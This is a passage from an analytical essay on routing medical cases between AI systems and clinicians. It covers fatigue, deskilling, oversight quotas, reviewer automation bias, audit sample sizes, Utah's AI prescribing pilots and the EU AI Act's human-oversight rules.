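A router that chooses well at first can choose badly later if its choices change the people it routes to. The clearest risk is fatigue. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They also found nine annotators in an image dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. Because these nine were identified by their decline, they don't show how common it is.

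Mou and colleagues give the router a memory of the person's recent results, so that it can defer to them less when their accuracy drops. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead make accuracy depend on how many cases the person has already handled. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after a short warm-up and then falls towards 70%. Both methods beat standard deferral, but in tests where the declines in accuracy were simulated.

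Each scan referred to a radiologist also tires her, which makes her less accurate on later scans. Suppose each scan she reads lowers her accuracy on every later one by 0.001, and she will read 50 more before her shift ends. Reading one extra scan now means 0.05 fewer right answers later, on average, so the router should refer it only if her advantage over the AI exceeds 0.05 plus the ordinary cost of a reading. Zhang and colleagues count every case as equal work, but a router that sends people only difficult cases could tire them faster than this assumption implies.

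Nash and colleagues raise this concern about AI that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Radiologists would be left with more complex cases, which could increase fatigue and errors, and they might lose their sense of what a normal image looks like. *Radiologist burnout* similarly argues that reading many normal scans helps radiologists recalibrate. But *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* warns that radiologists may be more likely to miss something if they spend most of the day on normal images. None of the three measured what happens when the mix changes, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

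Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists more frequent breaks, mixed case lists or some randomly assigned normal scans. Random assignment seems especially useful because it would also give the router recent data on how each radiologist performs on routine scans.

Most evidence on the effects of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

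A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The trial doesn't rule out a serious loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,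 Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but it studied only six people.

Doctors in these studies still performed every examination, with AI assistance. A router that sends all routine scans to the AI leaves doctors no practice on them, so they could lose more skill than in colonoscopy. Trainees may be affected most, since they need normal cases to learn from. Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees teaching lists of normal scans, or having them do second readings of scans that the AI has cleared.

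People's effort can change too. In Bhatt and colleagues' mathematics study, one participant said they "didn't even bother" with some difficult topics and usually handed them over. A router that learned from this person's results would have data only on the questions they chose to attempt. Other participants disliked having to hand over questions they could answer.

People may also change what they tell the router. When Fügener and colleagues delegated images automatically unless participants reported full certainty, participants reported higher certainty. For an image that 70% of people classified correctly, the fitted average certainty was about 3.3 out of 4, compared with 2.9 when participants chose whether to delegate. Some were probably exaggerating to keep the image. A hospital that routed cases by radiologists' stated confidence could have the same problem. To discourage exaggeration,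 it could reward them with the quadratic score, under which someone with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.79 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. The reward would have to matter more to them than keeping the case.

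## What human oversight costs and what it buys

A hospital may want a radiologist to read some scans even when the AI is more accurate on them. On one view, the hospital should weigh the drawbacks of this oversight against its benefits, including any errors that human review catches and, if patients want a person involved, the value the hospital places on that. Others treat oversight as a requirement that the hospital sets first, and the router then looks for the most accurate assignment that meets it.

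In the running example, perfect routing is right on 92% of cases and gives the radiologist the 30% that are rare. If the hospital requires her to handle at least 50%, she must also take 20% of all cases from the routine ones, on which the AI is more accurate by 0.05. Accuracy falls to

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.91,

or ten more wrong diagnoses per thousand cases. A minimum of 30% or less would cost nothing. Choosing her half of the cases at random would give 0.865, so it matters more which cases she gets than how many.

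### When the AI is better at everything

Suppose a new version of the AI is right on 97% of routine cases and 90% of rare ones, so it beats the radiologist on both. With unlimited capacity, a router that maximises accuracy sends the AI every case, and accuracy is 0.949. A lead of only 0.001 on each kind of case would have the same result. Wu and colleagues mention safety and employee satisfaction as reasons not to give everything to an AI, but the reward their router maximises includes neither, so only the quota keeps people involved.

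A hospital that prefers to weigh trade-offs could add a bonus to the radiologist's score for each case. A bonus of 0.06 would give her the rare cases, where the AI leads by 0.05, but not the routine ones, where it leads by 0.07. A minimum share of 30% gives the same assignments. As with the shadow prices derived earlier, every minimum share corresponds to some bonus.

The two views lead to different assignments when the AI improves again. If its accuracy on rare cases rises to 0.95, it leads the radiologist there by 0.10, and a bonus of 0.06 no longer gets her any cases. A 30% minimum still gives her cases, now routine ones, but it adds 21 wrong diagnoses per thousand cases, up from 15.

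The case for a fixed minimum is strongest when the measurements leave out the benefit of oversight. The 0.97 figure comes from past scans, and the next scanner may produce images that the AI misreads. Nobody knows how often such failures will happen, so nobody can reliably estimate the value of protecting against them. But if a hospital never calculates what it loses by keeping its minimum, that loss could grow without the hospital noticing.

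### Ways to build oversight in

Besides setting a minimum share, the hospital could bar the AI from some kinds of cases, have a person review its answers before release, or audit a random sample afterwards. The table shows each option applied to the improved AI. The review row assumes the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% to 3% of its right answers.

| Rule | Human readings per 1,000 cases | Accuracy | AI answers that a person checks |
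|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 0.949 | None |
| AI barred from rare cases | 300 | 0.934 | None |
| Radiologist handles at least 10% | 100 | 0.944 | None |
| Review of every answer before release | 1,000 | 0.946–0.965 | All |
| Random audit of 5% after release | 50 | 0.949 | A random 5% |

Bars and minimum shares assign some cases to people instead of the AI, but they don't check the AI's work on the rest. A bar is easy to explain and enforce, and it suits cases where a mistake would do irreversible harm, but it depends on recognising those cases in advance. If the router identifies only half of the rare cases, the AI will still read the other half.

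Sending radiologists a minimum share of cases keeps them in practice and gives the router recent data on their performance. However, a router that maximises accuracy will meet the minimum by sending them the cases where the AI's advantage is smallest, and these may not be the cases that most need a person.

Only review before release can stop an error from reaching the patient, but it takes the most human time and adds the delays and fatigue discussed earlier. Audits take little human time but usually come too late for the patient whose scan was misread. They protect later patients by showing when the AI has become less reliable.

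### How often reviewers catch the AI's errors

Let c be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the AI's accuracy is μ, accuracy after review is

μ(1 − w) + (1 − μ)c.

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, review raises accuracy only if c, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct, is more than 19 times w, the share of its right answers that they spoil. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors can therefore spoil at most 2.6% of the right answers. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, as the hospital's original AI was on rare scans, c only has to be more than 1.5 times w. So review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves, even if reviewers stay as good at finding its mistakes.

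Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how well radiologists resist wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard risk categories and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

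The experimenters chose the suggestions, so the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2023. In the main set, they made about a third of the suggestions wrong, and reviewers may be less alert when errors are much rarer. The figures are not direct estimates of c and w for the hospital, because choosing among several risk categories differs from choosing between two diagnoses. But they make it unsafe to assume that a reviewer who sees the AI's answer will catch most of its errors. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people who could overrule the AI did worse than the AI alone.

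The hospital could ask the radiologist to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. This protects her judgement but takes as long as an ordinary reading. The hospital could also measure c by planting wrong AI answers among the scans she reviews and correcting any she misses before they affect a patient. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, c is about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.07. The hospital can then estimate how many real errors she misses, assuming they are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If she correctly overturns 2% of the AI's answers, about 3.3% were wrong and she missed about 1.3%.

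### What random audits can show

Reviewing only the hard cases gives a biased picture of the AI. Suppose the original AI answers 1,000 routine scans, and the router refers the 100 on which the AI is least confident. The AI is right on 70 of those and on 880 of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If only the referred scans get a biopsy, its recorded accuracy is 70%, and the record omits the 20 errors among the confident answers. If a new scanner raised those 20 errors to 180, accuracy on the referred scans might not change, and the hospital would then have no warning.

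A random audit corrects this by checking every accepted answer with the same probability, however confident the AI was. If the hospital audits 10% of the 900 confident answers, it will find about two errors, each representing ten. Adding the 30 errors among the referred scans gives an estimate of 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 errors per thousand, which is correct. The same reweighting corrects old decision records. The estimate has a standard error of about 13 per thousand after 1,000 scans and about 4 after 10,000.

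The number of audits needed depends on the error rate that the hospital wants to rule out. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in n audited cases would be 0.98ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.98) = 148.3.

The hospital therefore needs 149 audited cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs 236 cases in all. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n.

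An AI with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail this test 78% of the time by making at least one error in 149 cases. A single error is therefore a reason to audit more cases, not proof that the AI exceeds the limit. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them needs 299 cases with no detected errors, and one who relies on a second reading instead of a biopsy will count some correct answers as errors.

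At 100 scans a day, 70 of them routine, a 5% audit checks 3.5 routine scans a day and takes about 43 days to reach the required 149. By then, the result may be out of date. Rare scans need a separate 149. When the new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy on routine scans from 0.95 to 0.80, the CUSUM test described earlier needs about 50 audited scans to raise an alarm. With a 5% audit, that takes two weeks and 1,000 routine scans, on which the AI makes about 100 more errors than the radiologist would. A 20% audit would reduce the extra errors to about 25 but require about ten more readings a day.

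### Utah's staged pilot

A pilot in Utah combines several of these methods. An AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription in the first stage, which has 100 patients. In the second stage, which has 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

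The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must handle hundreds of cases, agreeing with physicians at least 95% of the time and never missing a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a case or passes it to a person. Reviews are then weekly, and in the last stage monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot bars it from some cases, including severe acne and patients who are minors, pregnant or breastfeeding.

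The next table gives the chance that 100 or 500 reviewed cases include at least one serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If reviewers recognise every serious error and find none in 100 cases, they can rule out serious error rates above about 3%. Finding none in 500 cases rules out rates above 0.6%. The stages can detect common failures but not rare ones. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

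Small groups of patients are even harder to check. If 2% of applicants were pregnant and the AI failed to stop half of them, there would be a 37% chance of no missed stops among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of none among the first 500. Developers can test such rules more efficiently with invented cases, and the Utah Office of AI Policy has outside auditors stress-test the system's safeguards.

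The agreement threshold is also unreliable on a small sample. With 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach the 95% threshold 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would miss it 21% of the time. With 500 cases, the AI with the 92% rate would pass less than 1% of the time.

Agreement rates can also overstate accuracy. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If clinicians noticed only half of the errors and never rejected a correct recommendation, a 96% agreement rate would mean that 8% of the recommendations were wrong.

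An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, uses larger numbers. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before release and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then to check 5–10% each month. The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This is an improvement because 250 prescriptions spread evenly over ten groups would give each group only 25, and finding no errors in 25 would rule out only error rates above 11%, instead of the 1.2% that 250 would allow.

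About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed cases where the AI and clinicians disagreed and rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Such analyses can't reveal errors that the clinicians also missed. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested the AI without them. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

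Utah's rules separate responsibility for a prescription from the decision to issue it. Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has read it first. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. If oversight is meant to ensure that somebody answers for mistakes, a person doesn't have to review every case. But a physician can't reasonably answer for a system without knowing how it performs and being able to stop it. Audits show how it performs, and stopping it is partly automatic, since a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review.

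### What the EU AI Act requires

Bhatt and colleagues reserve high-risk decisions for people because they read the EU AI Act as requiring a human in the loop for every such decision. They call their rule simplistic, and it is stricter than the Act.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its answers and stop it. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

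Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve every decision. It would allow a hospital to let an AI read routine scans alone, for example, if staff could monitor the AI properly and step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police and border work. Assigning every high-risk case to a person would not be enough to comply, because Article 14 still applies to any high-risk AI that person consults.

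European data protection law comes closer to Bhatt and colleagues' reading. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene.

The AI Act's duties of human oversight don't apply yet. After this year's amendments, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and lending, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The latter probably cover most diagnostic systems. Most of the Act's other rules already apply, including the bans on certain uses and the rules for general-purpose models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines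 Extended to December 2027*, notes that duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI also apply already, and reports that the delay didn't change the content of the oversight duties for the listed areas. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

It is still unclear how much monitoring counts as effective oversight, or whether a 5% audit would be enough. Technical standards are supposed to help, because the Act presumes that a system that meets them complies with the corresponding requirements, but only the quality management standard had appeared by October 2026.

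The router may itself be a high-risk system. The Act lists as high-risk any AI that allocates work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that evaluates workers' performance. A router that learns each radiologist's accuracy and assigns scans accordingly could fit that description. The hospital would then have to make sure people could oversee the router too, and override its assignments.
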